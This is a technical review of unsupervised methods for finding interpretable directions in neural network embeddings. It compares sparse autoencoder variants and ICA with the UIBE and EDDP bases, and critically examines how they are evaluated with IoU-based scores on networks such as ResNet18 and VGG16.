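The *encoder* projects x onto M reading directions and adds a bias to each result. The sparsifier S sets most of these numbers to zero to give the code z. The *decoder* multiplies each remaining entry by its writing direction, a column of W_dec, then adds the results and a bias b to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the squared error. Nobody specifies what an entry should stand for, but because only a few entries may be active for any embedding, each one has to specialise in a pattern that recurs in the data.

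The older way of enforcing sparsity is an *L1 penalty*, which adds λ times the sum of the amounts in z to the loss. For a single direction of length one and an embedding whose projection onto it is a, the best amount minimises (a − z)² + λz. The solution is z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a projection of 0.1 becomes 0 and a projection of 1 becomes 0.8. The penalty removes small amounts but also shrinks all the others. It works only if the writing directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving the amounts and doubling the lengths of the directions.

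A *top-k* autoencoder keeps the k largest entries without shrinking them and sets the rest to zero. Its drawback is that a blank wall gets as many active entries as a busy street. *BatchTopK* keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, so k is an average and a busy patch can use more. Benson and colleagues found that, at 16 active entries, the L1 version reconstructed their embeddings slightly less well than BatchTopK.

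Limiting the number of active entries also makes the reconstruction error depend on how the axes are rotated. With one active entry per patch, the best reconstruction of the earlier grass patch, A = (1, 1), on the natural axes is (1, 0) or (0, 1), with a squared error of 1. The sand patch, B = (1, −1), has the same error. Turning the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with the concept directions and reduces both errors to zero.

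The table compares this approach with UIBE's.

| | UIBE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most D | Usually several times D |
| Angles between them | Perpendicular | Any |
| Code for a patch | Yes or no for each detector | An amount for each entry, mostly zero |
| Goal of training | Assign each patch to few detectors | Rebuild each embedding from few directions |
| Source of sparsity | Entropy loss | L1 penalty or a fixed k |
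| Protection against an all-zero code | Maximum activation loss | Reconstruction error |
| Protection against unused directions | A quota for each detector | In some versions, a loss that revives dead entries |
| Reading and writing directions | The same | Separate |

UIBE's margin loss penalises answers near the threshold, but an SAE has no equivalent. In an SAE, an entry of 0.01 counts as active just as an entry of 5 does, and the decoder can use the exact amounts to store information unrelated to the concept. The margin loss reduces how much information UIBE can store this way.

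### Dictionaries with yes-or-no codes

Faint activations cause trouble in practice. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) give an example from a small language model, in which an entry responds to Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range but to many other kinds of text in the bottom 30%. To remove this ambiguity, they keep the k largest entries and replace each positive one with 1, so the decoder receives only whether each entry is on.

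A hard step has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so UIBE uses a sigmoid during its search. Binary dictionaries instead use a *straight-through estimator*, which passes the hard 0 or 1 to the decoder but computes the gradient as if the step were a sigmoid. For example, if the encoder outputs 0.3, the decoder receives a 1 and the optimiser uses the slope of a plain sigmoid at 0.3, which is 0.24. The optimiser can use this substitute slope to determine which way to move the encoder's output to make a 1 more or less likely. Since the decoder never receives a graded value during training, it can't learn to depend on one.

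Quirke and colleagues mainly tested *transcoders*, which have the architecture of an SAE but predict a layer's output from its input. For 400 entries at a time, they had a language model describe each entry from examples, then use the description to distinguish passages that activate the entry from an equal number of random ones. In the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2-135M, binary entries scored at least as well as graded ones. But when the researchers weighted each entry by how often it fires, the graded entries scored slightly higher. Some binary entries fired on more than half of all tokens (words or pieces of words) and had no recognisable theme, while no graded entry fired on more than 10 per cent. The binary versions also worsened the model's predictions more when inserted into it.

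They call the result negative and suspect that mixed meanings can't be eliminated, since removing them from the faint activations made them reappear in the frequent entries. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because top-k limits how many entries each token activates but not how often any one entry fires, so the training objective did nothing to prevent frequent entries. In a single run on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, binary entries scored higher even after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests.

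An objective that does target frequency comes from Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They project each embedding onto four times as many directions as it has dimensions, turn every result into 0 or 1, and again use a sigmoid's slope for the gradient. Besides the reconstruction error, they penalise

−Σ m_i log₂ m_i

where m_i is the fraction of a batch of 512 embeddings for which entry i is on. A further term penalises covariance between entries. UIBE's entropy measures how many detectors share one patch, whereas this quantity measures how often each entry is on across many embeddings. It has a quirk, since −m log₂ m peaks at m ≈ 0.37 and returns to zero at m = 1. For an entry that is on 60 per cent of the time, this term alone would favour being on always. In practice, Cho and colleagues report that their entries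 fire rarely.

They compared five kinds of autoencoder with their own on four layers of one Llama language model and one layer of another. The binary version had the most active entries in four of the five cases. At layer 11 of the smaller model, it had 5,464, compared with 3,417 for a top-k SAE of the same size. However, its average interpretability score was lower, at 0.36 against 0.44. This score is the share of an entry's held-out tokens that a language model classifies as fitting the entry's description. They attribute the lower score to the binary version capturing complex features that are hard to put into words, but the numbers would be the same if the extra entries were just less meaningful.

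Another of their experiments shows the drawbacks of a yes-or-no code. When they merged the binary entries in groups of four into graded amounts, keeping the number of writing directions the same, the reconstruction error fell by 40 per cent and the number of active entries by almost half. If a network represents brightness as a continuous quantity, a binary dictionary needs several entries to record its level, so an engineer who counts entries will find several "features" where the network has one.

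Binary codes don't have to be overcomplete. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) compresses the embedding of a whole document into 8 to 32 bits. During training, the encoder gives each bit a probability p of being on, the decoder receives bits drawn at random with those probabilities, and the gradient passes through p. Several of its losses resemble UIBE's. One pushes each p towards 0 or 1, another pushes all bits to turn on equally often, and a third keeps the number of ones per document near a target. With 16 bits and a target of six ones, the codes for 127,600 news items averaged 5.94 ones and included 12,174 different combinations.

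UIBE's codes are far sparser, with about 0.5 per cent of detectors on compared with 37 per cent, so a single active UIBE detector gives more information about a patch. Iacus and Qi rely more on combinations of bits to identify groups of documents. They caution that the complete codes depend partly on where training started. Their encoder is also nonlinear, so a bit doesn't correspond to a direction and a threshold in the embedding space.

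### Extracting overlapping directions in sequence

If directions are perpendicular, projecting an embedding onto each of them recovers the amount of each concept exactly, so one pass of projections is enough for UIBE. One pass usually isn't enough for an overcomplete dictionary, because once the other concepts' writing directions span the whole space, no reading direction is perpendicular to all of them. The encoder then has to suppress the interference with its biases and sparsifier, which works well only when the overlaps are small.

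Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that one-pass encoders favour dictionaries with nearly perpendicular directions, even when the concepts in the data overlap strongly. For example, suppose a two-dimensional layer writes "car" along (1, 0), "van" along (0.8, 0.6) and "red" along (0, 1), and a slightly red car has the embedding (1, 0.3). Projecting the embedding onto these directions gives 1 for car, 0.98 for van and 0.3 for red. A top-2 encoder that uses these projections keeps car and van, misses red, and reconstructs the embedding as (1.78, 0.59).

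Their alternative, MP-SAE, builds its encoder from *matching pursuit*, an algorithm from signal processing that extracts one direction at a time:

1. Start with the whole embedding, minus a bias, as the residual.
2. Project the residual onto every direction and choose the largest result.
3. Record that amount, and subtract the amount times the direction from the residual.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new residual.

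For the red car, the first round selects "car" with an amount of 1 and leaves a residual of (0, 0.3). The projection onto "van" drops from 0.98 to 0.18, since most of it came from the car. The projection onto "red" is still 0.3, so the second round selects "red" and the reconstruction is exact. After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just selected, so its squared length falls by the square of the recorded amount. More rounds therefore never make the reconstruction worse.

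Matching pursuit can still make mistakes because it is greedy. If the car is redder, with the embedding (1, 0.5), its projection onto "van" is 1.1, the largest of any direction, so the algorithm selects "van" in the first round. Later rounds can reduce the remaining error but can't undo that choice.

For their main experiment, Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAE and four one-pass autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 directions, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than the others at every level of sparsity they tried. When they enlarged the dictionary while holding the number of active directions at ten, MP-SAE kept improving after the one-pass autoencoders had stopped.

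They also measured overlap with the *Babel function*. For each direction, it adds up the absolute cosines with the r other directions that overlap with it most, then takes the largest of these sums. By this measure, MP-SAE's whole dictionary overlapped more than the others' did, but the directions it chose for any one image overlapped less. MP-SAE chose directions that look like whole digits first and ones that look like pen strokes later. For a zero with a stroke inside it, two directions were enough to recover the general shape.

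The reconstruction advantage also appeared on four large vision networks, with 25 times as many directions as dimensions. The paper contradicts itself on whether the pattern of overlaps is the same for these networks. Neither experiment tested whether people find the directions easier to name. MP-SAE also takes more compute to run, because it must compare the residual with the dictionary again for each direction it extracts.

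### Does a larger dictionary pay?

If networks store far more concepts than they have dimensions, a method limited to D directions should do badly against one with many times as many. Liu and Han test this in *ICA Lens* by applying independent component analysis to three language models. They fitted at most D directions per layer to a million embeddings. By comparison, each of the hundreds of SAEs in the public collection *Gemma Scope* was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took more than a fifth of the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

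ICA needed other adjustments besides rescaling the embeddings to length one. The standard algorithm accepts a result only when every direction has stopped changing, so a few that keep changing can cause a whole layer to be rejected. Liu and Han also accepted layers in which 95 per cent of the directions had stopped changing, and otherwise tried again with half as many directions. On GPT-2 Small, the rescaling and the looser rule together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

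Liu and Han then drew 50 directions at random from each model and had experts label the side, positive or negative, with the strongest response. The experts labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. A second expert checked each of these labels by writing sentences that should activate the direction and matched sentences that shouldn't. For example, a direction labelled "after" responded more strongly than any other direction to "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", but almost not at all when "through" replaced it. The check supported 121 of the 127 labels and partly supported the other six. This is good evidence that people can interpret most ICA directions, but it doesn't show whether ICA or SAEs produce more interpretable directions, because they didn't label SAE entries in the same way.

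Two further tests compare the methods. The first, *sparse probing*, trains a classifier on only the few entries that best separate texts on a given topic from other texts, then measures its accuracy. Over eight datasets, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma 2, it also beat smaller SAEs. The second test zeroes the entries most associated with a topic. If the entries are good, removing them should make that topic harder to recognise without affecting others. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or moderate number of entries were removed, but the SAEs matched or overtook it when more were removed. Liu and Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings.

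The two methods find related but different directions. For the 50 ICA directions sampled in each model, the median cosine similarity with the nearest SAE direction was between 0.42 and 0.44. The probing results show that a compact basis is enough for topics that already have labels, such as sport or business news. They are weaker evidence about rare or narrow concepts, for which a large dictionary should help most.

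Benson and colleagues find a much clearer advantage for large dictionaries, but in reconstruction. They studied AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that turn satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land into a vector, with 64 and 128 dimensions respectively. They trained SAEs with 512 to 2,048 directions and compared them with PCA, ICA and NMF on 100,000 held-out patches. The SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than all three methods on both models and at every level of sparsity.

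The comparison also included an SAE whose 1,024 writing directions were random and fixed, so it could learn only how to choose among them. The table shows how much of the variance each method left unexplained with 16 active entries.

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 principal components | 30% | 48% |
| SAE with fixed random directions | 22% | 47% |
| Fully trained SAE | 2.7% | 8.4% |

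An SAE outperforms PCA partly because it is more flexible. PCA uses the same 16 directions for every pixel, whereas an SAE selects 16 of 1,024 for each pixel, and the selection alone can carry up to 116 bits. This flexibility achieves little with the random directions, so most of the improvement comes from learning directions that fit the data.

Better reconstruction didn't clearly make the directions more interpretable. To test this, Benson and colleagues sorted the classes of existing land-cover maps into 20 groups, such as water and cropland, and counted how many groups each direction could predict. A typical AlphaEarth unit predicted 12 groups and a typical principal component nine. In one trained SAE, 88 per cent of the entries predicted at most one group, but this is weak evidence that they were more interpretable, because 80 per cent predicted none and the SAE with random directions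 did just as well, at 89 per cent.

Sparsity explains the similar scores. To pass the test, an entry must score at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An entry that is on for a fraction f of a group's pixels and for nothing else scores 0.5 + f/2, so it must cover at least 30 per cent of the group to pass. An average SAE entry is on for only 1.6 per cent of all pixels, so it rarely covers enough of any group. On the Earth embeddings, a learned dictionary clearly helps reconstruct the vectors, but this count is no evidence that it better identifies what they represent.

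### Feature splitting

A large dictionary can also divide one concept among several directions. Suppose a layer represents palms as (1, 0.3) and conifers as (1, −0.3), and both are equally common. A single "tree" direction along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each patch. Separate directions for palms and conifers leave no error and still need only one active entry per patch. The training loss therefore favors this *feature splitting* whenever the dictionary has an unused direction, and the general "tree" detector disappears.

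Benson and colleagues picked out three SAE entries that respond mainly to woody vegetation. For one, 80 per cent of its 2,000 most active patches lay in a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91 per cent lay in subarctic and continental climates. The SAE seems to separate kinds of forest that the land-cover maps don't distinguish. But nearby forests also share a climate, and when the researchers divided forest patches at random into compact regions of the same size, those regions matched the climate maps about as well. The researchers also found that the leading SAE entries were in effect the leading principal components cut into pieces, each covering one region of the world. An engineer might mistake such pieces for different kinds of vegetation when the network represents a single gradual change.

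The reconstruction error doesn't show when to stop adding directions. Going from 512 to 2,048 directions changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. Quirke and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the dictionary grows until it has a separate entry for every training example and reconstructs the data perfectly by simply listing it.

### Feature absorption

Splitting produces several detectors that together cover the concept, but *feature absorption*, which *A is for Absorption* found in its toy model, leaves the general detector with gaps. If "car" and "wheel" again lie along the perpendicular directions c and h, a car patch that shows a wheel has the embedding c + h. With separate entries, this patch needs one unit of each, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a spare direction can add (c + h)/√2, which reconstructs the patch equally well with a coefficient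 of 1.41. The penalty falls by 29 per cent, and the "car" entry is now off for every car patch that shows a wheel.

Absorption is hard to notice from examples, because every patch that activates the "car" entry does show a car. The error shows only in car patches that don't activate the entry, and an engineer has to know where cars are to find them. UIBE can form a direction that mixes concepts only by rotating the original directions away, whereas an overcomplete dictionary can add the mixture and keep the originals.

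*Matryoshka* autoencoders counter this by also requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct each embedding by itself. That part, a fifth of the dictionary in the Earth comparison, has too few directions to give every combination its own, so a general "car" entry is more useful there if it also responds to the patches with wheels. The added requirement barely reduced accuracy in the Earth comparison. With 16 active entries, the reconstructions of AlphaEarth embeddings had an average cosine of 0.99 with the originals, the same as without the requirement.

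## How well do the discovered directions match human concepts?

UIBE and its successors search for directions without using annotations, but their developers then use annotations to test the results. In the most detailed tests, a typical detector's positive results are usually correct, but it misses most of the patches that show its concept. Several detectors also often match the same concept, while other concepts have no detector.

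### Giving each detector a name

For UIBE, Doumanoglou and colleagues adapted Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues had devised for single units. They divide the annotated images into training and validation splits. On the training split, they compute each detector's IoU with every concept and name the detector after the concept with the highest IoU. The detector's score is its IoU with that concept on the validation split.

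The second split guards against lucky matches. Comparing 512 detectors with the 1,197 concepts in Broden gives about 613,000 pairs, and choosing the best concept for each detector favours matches that look good by chance on the images used to choose them. Such matches are unlikely to recur on new images.

The natural axes have no learned thresholds, so the comparison applies Bau and colleagues' rule to them, and each unit marks its top 0.5 per cent of outputs. UIBE uses learned thresholds, so its detectors can cover larger or smaller areas as needed. This could give UIBE an advantage unrelated to its directions. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the total area, a detector that marks 0.5 per cent of it can't have an IoU above 0.1, however good its direction is. A stricter comparison would also fit a threshold to each natural axis.

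### Three scores for a whole basis

To compare bases, we need to combine hundreds of IoUs into one number. Bau and colleagues counted the detectors and distinct concepts above a bar of 0.04. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid choosing a bar by averaging the count over every possible bar ξ between 0 and 1:

S1 = ∫₀¹ (number of detectors with an IoU of at least ξ) dξ

S2 = ∫₀¹ (number of distinct concepts with a detector whose IoU is at least ξ) dξ

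The integral S1 equals the sum of all the detectors' IoUs, because a detector with an IoU of 0.3 counts at every threshold from 0 to 0.3 and so adds 0.3 to S1. The integral S2 equals the sum of the best IoU for each distinct concept, because a concept counts until the threshold passes the IoU of its best detector.

Suppose a basis has two "grass" detectors with IoUs of 0.30 and 0.20, a "sky" detector with 0.25 and a "wheel" detector with 0.05. S1 is 0.80, and S2 is 0.60 because it counts only the better grass detector. Adding a third grass detector with an IoU of 0.20 raises S1 to 1.00 and leaves S2 unchanged.

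S1 therefore increases with every repeated concept and, because it isn't divided by the number of directions, with the size of the basis. In an extreme example from 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues found that 1,280 principal components for EfficientNet had an S1 of 48.0, compared with 40.4 for the same number of directions from their own method. But the principal components had an S2 of only 3.1, compared with 19.1 for their method, so nearly all of the components' S1 came from repeats of a few concepts.

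In 2024, Doumanoglou and colleagues added an impurity score, S3, to measure whether a detector responds only to the concept it is named after. It uses a table with one row for each detector and one column for each concept, where the entry a_ic is the IoU of detector i with concept c. In the ideal table, p_ic is 1 for the detector's own concept and 0 for all others. S3 is the root mean square difference between the two:

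S3 = √(average over all entries of (p_ic − a_ic)²)

A perfect basis has an S3 of 0. S3 can in principle reach 1, but its practical range is far narrower because almost every entry in both tables is close to zero. With 1,197 concepts, a basis whose detectors overlapped with no concept would be wrong by 1 in a single entry per row and score 1/√1197 = 0.029. The bases measured on ResNet18 score close to that, between 0.0256 and 0.0272. Most of each score comes from detectors matching their own concepts poorly. If every natural axis had an IoU of 0.07 with its own concept, which is the average, and 0 with every other concept, S3 would already be 0.0269, compared with the measured 0.0272. We therefore learn little about exclusivity from S3 that we could not already guess from S1.

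### The first experiments

In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues tested UIBE mainly on ResNet18, trained to classify Places365 scenes, and VGG16, trained to classify ImageNet images. They first removed the inactive classifier loss, which gives every detector a quota of patches. S1 fell well below its value for the natural basis on both networks. S2 was slightly above its value for the natural basis on ResNet18, but not on VGG16. Tripling the weight of the margin loss made little difference.

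We would expect this drop in S1 if many detectors stopped responding. A detector that never returns yes has an IoU of zero, so it adds nothing to S1. Such detectors affect S2 less because it requires only one good detector per concept.

With the quotas restored, S1 rose well above the natural basis on both networks for all four values of τ tested, from 0.3 to 0.9. Higher values of τ helped more on VGG16 than on ResNet18. S2 improved clearly on ResNet18 but stayed about level with the natural basis on VGG16 at every value of τ. So on VGG16, UIBE improved the detectors but not the range of concepts they covered. UIBE also scored higher than the natural basis on two older networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

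### Adding the network's predictions

The 2024 method keeps UIBE's four losses and adds a fifth, which favours directions whose removal makes the network's classification uncertain. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared this classifier-guided basis with UIBE and the natural basis on three networks. The third, a ResNet50, was trained to recognise actions in frames from the Moments in Time video collection, and they tested it on Broden Action, a version of Broden with action labels. The mean IoU in the table is S1 divided by the number of directions, which is 512 for the first two networks and 2,048 for ResNet50.

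| Network | Basis | S1 | Mean IoU | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Natural | 35.5 | 0.07 | 18.3 | 0.0272 |
| ResNet18 | UIBE | 60.9 | 0.12 | 28.4 | 0.0259 |
| ResNet18 | Classifier-guided | 69.4 | 0.14 | 31.5 | 0.0256 |
| VGG16 | Natural | 34.7 | 0.07 | 11.9 | 0.0271 |
| VGG16 | UIBE | 47.6 | 0.09 | 11.7 | 0.0265 |
| VGG16 | Classifier-guided | 49.0 | 0.10 | 12.1 | 0.0264 |
| ResNet50 | Natural | 90.8 | 0.04 | 16.2 | 0.0230 |
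| ResNet50 | UIBE | 124.7 | 0.06 | 18.5 | 0.0229 |
| ResNet50 | Classifier-guided | 131.7 | 0.06 | 26.9 | 0.0225 |

The natural basis of ResNet50 has an S1 more than twice that of ResNet18 because it has four times as many detectors, even though its average detector is worse.

UIBE improves S1 on all three networks. Its effect on S2 ranges from a 55 per cent gain on ResNet18 to a slight loss on VGG16. The guided basis has the best scores throughout, but the scores are given without a spread over repeated searches, so a difference as small as that between 12.1 and 11.7 on VGG16 may be chance.

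A higher S2 can mean that a basis covers more concepts, or that it detects the same number more accurately. On ResNet18, 439 natural detectors score above the 0.04 threshold, and they cover 201 distinct concepts. UIBE has 423 detectors above the threshold, which also cover 201 concepts, so its gain in S2 on this network comes mostly from detecting concepts more accurately. The guided basis has 484 detectors above the threshold, covering 221 concepts.

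Repeated concepts are much more common on ResNet50. UIBE has 1,582 detectors above the threshold but only 203 distinct concepts, an average of nearly eight detectors per concept. Three colours account for 99 of the detectors.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also note that the guided basis matches what each network learned to do. On the scene classifier, it has 258 scene detectors, more than twice UIBE's 117. But the natural basis already had 261, so on this network the new loss mainly restores scene detectors that UIBE lost in its rotation. Their evidence from the action classifier is stronger, because the guided basis there has 1,082 action detectors covering 120 actions, compared with 336 covering 86 in the natural basis and 140 covering 73 in UIBE.

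Scene names need care because Broden applies each scene label to the whole image rather than a region. A detector that responds only to the pews in photographs of churches may therefore get the name "church".

### How low is an IoU of 0.12?

UIBE's mean IoU on ResNet18 is 0.12. If a detector and its concept cover areas of equal size and share a fraction f of each, the IoU is f/(2 − f). They therefore share only 21 per cent of each area at an IoU of 0.12, and less than 8 per cent at the threshold of 0.04. At either level, the detector's maps disagree with the hand-drawn outlines much more than they agree.

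The match is still far better than chance. A detector that marked a random 0.5 per cent of the area would have an expected overlap equivalent to an IoU of at most 0.005 with any concept. Detectors also vary widely around the average, and a few good ones can be useful even if the rest are poor.

An IoU of 1 isn't a realistic target either. On ResNet18, each cell of the 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels of a standard photograph, so even a detector that is right about every cell draws blocky outlines. The annotations are also imperfect, as disagreements between ADE20K's annotators show. A better yardstick is the IoU of detectors trained with labels on the same layer, which averaged 0.20 on ResNet18 in the 2025 experiments of Doumanoglou and colleagues. The mean IoU of UIBE's detectors is a bit more than half of that, although the two means are over different sets of concepts.

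### Giving up right angles

UIBE's 2025 successor, Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP), no longer requires the directions to be at right angles and uses the network's predictions during the search. Its two versions, EDDP-U and EDDP-C, differ in how they use these predictions. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared both with the natural basis and principal component analysis on five networks. The table gives S2 with as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

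| Network | Natural | PCA | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18.7 | 5.6 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| VGG16 | 10.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| EfficientNet | 7.1 | 3.1 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 32.1 | 31.2 |
| ResNet50 | 16.6 | 3.6 | 33.0 | 36.0 |

EDDP increases S2 by a factor of about two or more on four of the five networks. VGG16 is the exception, as it was in 2023 and 2024. There, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) with 384 directions scored 9.7, against 9.4 for EDDP-U. The training images alone can't explain VGG16's result, since EfficientNet and Inception-v3 were also trained on ImageNet.

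On ResNet18, EDDP-C has 407 detectors above the 0.04 threshold, slightly fewer than the natural basis's 414, but they cover 269 distinct concepts instead of 204. The number of distinct objects rises from 43 to 66 and the number of scenes from 135 to 165. UIBE's gain on the same network did not include an increase in the number of distinct concepts.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also scored the detectors patch by patch. *Precision* is the share of the patches a detector flags that contain the concept, and *recall* is the share of the concept's patches that it flags. EDDP-C's detectors have an average precision of 0.81 and an average recall of 0.20. If 100 patches show grass, a detector with these values flags 20 of them and about five patches without grass. The natural basis has a precision of 0.69 and the same recall, while PCA has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.14.

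An EDDP detector's positive results are therefore generally reliable, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. An engineer who uses the detectors to find every image that contains some feature, such as a watermark, could miss some. She can still use them to learn what a direction responds to, because that requires only a sample of correct positives.

The comparison with PCA and NMF is somewhat uneven. PCA doesn't come with thresholds, so Doumanoglou and colleagues had to choose them, and they let PCA's detectors fire more often than the natural basis detectors. On ResNet18, about ten of the 512 PCA detectors, or 2 per cent, fire on the average patch, which limits their IoU with small concepts. A concept that covers 0.2 per cent of the area can't have an IoU above 0.1 with a detector that marks 2 per cent. With this many components, NMF just returns the natural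 basis. The researchers acknowledge that both methods may do worse when they have to cover all classes at once. Their results show that EDDP finds a wider range of concepts than PCA and NMF in this setting, but the researchers don't test class-by-class methods such as ICE and CRAFT.

### What made the difference?

EDDP differs from UIBE in several ways. To separate the effects of these changes, Doumanoglou and colleagues ran the search with and without keeping the directions at right angles, and with and without the network's predictions. The first row of the table is UIBE with a newer optimisation scheme, which sets a target for most losses instead of adding them all with fixed weights. The last row is EDDP-U. Each cell gives S1, then S2.

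| Search | ResNet18, 448 directions | EfficientNet, 1,120 | ResNet50, 1,792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | 54.3 / 26.4 | 46.9 / 14.4 | 121.7 / 29.4 |
| Right angles and predictions | 54.6 / 26.1 | 52.9 / 16.4 | 137.8 / 33.0 |
| Free angles | 47.1 / 29.0 | 28.7 / 16.0 | 157.5 / 30.8 |
| Free angles and predictions | 47.5 / 32.1 | 31.4 / 16.5 | 162.9 / 34.2 |

EDDP-U, which uses the predictions and doesn't require the directions to be at right angles, always gets the best S2, but often by a small margin. On EfficientNet and ResNet50, a search that uses the predictions but keeps the directions at right angles scores almost as high. Dropping the right-angle requirement improves S2 much only on ResNet18, where using the predictions helps only if that requirement is dropped.

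The perpendicular searches have a higher S1 than the free-angle searches on ResNet18 and EfficientNet. On ResNet18, their detectors also have better recall (0.30 against 0.22) but lower precision (0.71 against 0.83). An engineer who needs to find as many instances of a concept as possible might therefore prefer the older perpendicular constraint.

The free searches in the table include two extra losses that EDDP needs to replace the right-angle requirement. One focuses on patches that too many detectors respond to, and the other keeps any one detector from responding to too many patches. Without either loss, dropping the right-angle requirement lowered S2 on ResNet18 from 26.4 to 19.1, about the level of the natural basis, and S1 from 54.3 to 40.9. Adding the first loss brought S2 back to 25.4, and adding the second raised it to 29.0. Besides encoding the assumption that concepts are independent,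 the right-angle requirement evidently kept the detectors from crowding around the same patches.

### Comparison with detectors trained on labels

Comparing unsupervised directions with a supervised basis shows how much an engineer loses by working without labels. In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues compared UIBE's 512 directions on ResNet18 and VGG16 with the 660 supervised object and part detectors whose angles they also measured. They renamed UIBE's detectors using only objects and parts so that both sets had the same vocabulary.

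UIBE had a clearly higher S1 than the supervised basis on both networks, and on VGG16 even the natural basis scored higher than the supervised one. This is surprising at first, because the supervised detectors were trained on the same annotations that define the score, and their S1 is a sum over 660 detectors, compared with 512 for UIBE. To have a higher sum with fewer detectors, UIBE needed an average IoU per detector at least 29 per cent higher.

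The explanation is probably that a supervised basis must include a detector for every concept on its list, even small and rare things that are hard to outline on a coarse grid. UIBE's detectors are labeled only after they are found, and each gets the label that fits it best. If five of them fit "sky" well, S1 counts all five. Doumanoglou and colleagues add that UIBE can also give several detectors to a concept that the network represents along several directions. The S1 scores are consistent with both explanations and don't distinguish between them.

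The supervised basis scored higher on S2, by a particularly wide margin on ResNet18. It has 660 different names by construction, so its S1 and S2 are equal. UIBE can have at most 512 different names and has far fewer in practice. In the 2024 counts for ResNet18, 269 of UIBE's detectors matched an object or part, but they covered only 63 different ones, an average of more than four detectors each. This repetition puts UIBE at a greater disadvantage than its smaller size, which gives the supervised basis 29 per cent more terms. Excluding scenes was a further disadvantage for UIBE, since they made up 110 of its 201 distinct concepts in those counts.

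The 2025 comparison removes most of these differences. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained supervised detectors on ResNet18 only for the roughly 270 concepts used to name EDDP-C's 512 detectors. They also tried two ways of improving EDDP's detectors with labels. In one, they merged all detectors with the same name into a single detector that returns yes if any of them does. In the other, they kept the directions but used annotations to choose better thresholds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

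| Detectors | Precision | Recall | F1 | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| EDDP-C | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 50.3 | 37.0 |
| EDDP-C, merged by name | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| EDDP-C, thresholds from labels | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | – | – |

On this list of concepts, EDDP's S2 score is two thirds of the supervised basis's. The choice of concepts favours EDDP, because concepts that EDDP failed to find don't count towards the supervised basis's score. EDDP also scores lower on S1, even though S1 is a sum over detectors and EDDP has nearly twice as many.

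The main weakness is low recall. The thresholds are partly responsible, since choosing them with labels closes about half of the gap in F1. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the cause is the strict sparsity requirement. Under EDDP, the average patch gets 1.28 positive answers, compared with 3.08 from the supervised detectors. A patch that shows a car, a wheel and a road should get three, so a search that pushes towards one will suppress correct answers along with wrong ones.

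The rest of the gap comes from the directions, and changing the threshold can't close it. Average precision, which is calculated across all possible thresholds, is 0.47 for EDDP and 0.77 for the supervised detectors.

Merging detectors with the same name raises recall, so the duplicates find different parts of the concept, as Doumanoglou and colleagues point out. But the sum of IoUs falls from 37.0 for the best single detectors to 30.8 for the merged ones, when it should rise if the duplicates divided each concept cleanly between them. The weaker duplicates evidently add more wrong area than right. Some of them probably respond to something else and were given the name only because nothing on the list fits better.

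### Labels used for tuning

Doumanoglou and colleagues tuned the 2024 settings to maximise S2 on annotations from Broden's training split. The final scores come from Broden's validation split, so no image used in the tuning appears in the final test. But the tuning and the test use the same concepts and the same score, so the results on ResNet18 and VGG16 show what UIBE can do when tuned to find Broden's concepts.

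The guided basis also received extra tuning. After fixing the other weights, the researchers ran 80 more trials on ResNet18 and 20 on VGG16 to find the best weight for the fifth loss. This weight sets how much the network's predictions influence the basis. They chose 0.25 for ResNet18 and 0.05, the lowest value the search allowed, for VGG16, the one network where the predictions barely helped.

ResNet50 is a better test of how the method works without annotations, because its settings came from ResNet18 and weren't tuned further. The guided basis improved most on ResNet50, with an S2 of 26.9 against UIBE's 18.5, a gain of 45.8 per cent. This suggests that the settings can carry over to another network and task. It doesn't show that they would work on very different images, because Broden Action is Broden with more images and concepts added.

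The size of that gain may also depend more on the settings than on the predictions. In the 2025 experiments, Doumanoglou and colleagues ran a perpendicular search without predictions on the same kind of ResNet50, using the new optimisation scheme. Its S2 was 29.4 with 1,792 directions, higher than either score from 2024, including that of the guided search. The natural basis scored almost the same in both papers, at 16.2 and 16.6, so the scores appear comparable. UIBE's score of 18.5 therefore probably understates what the four original losses can achieve on this network.

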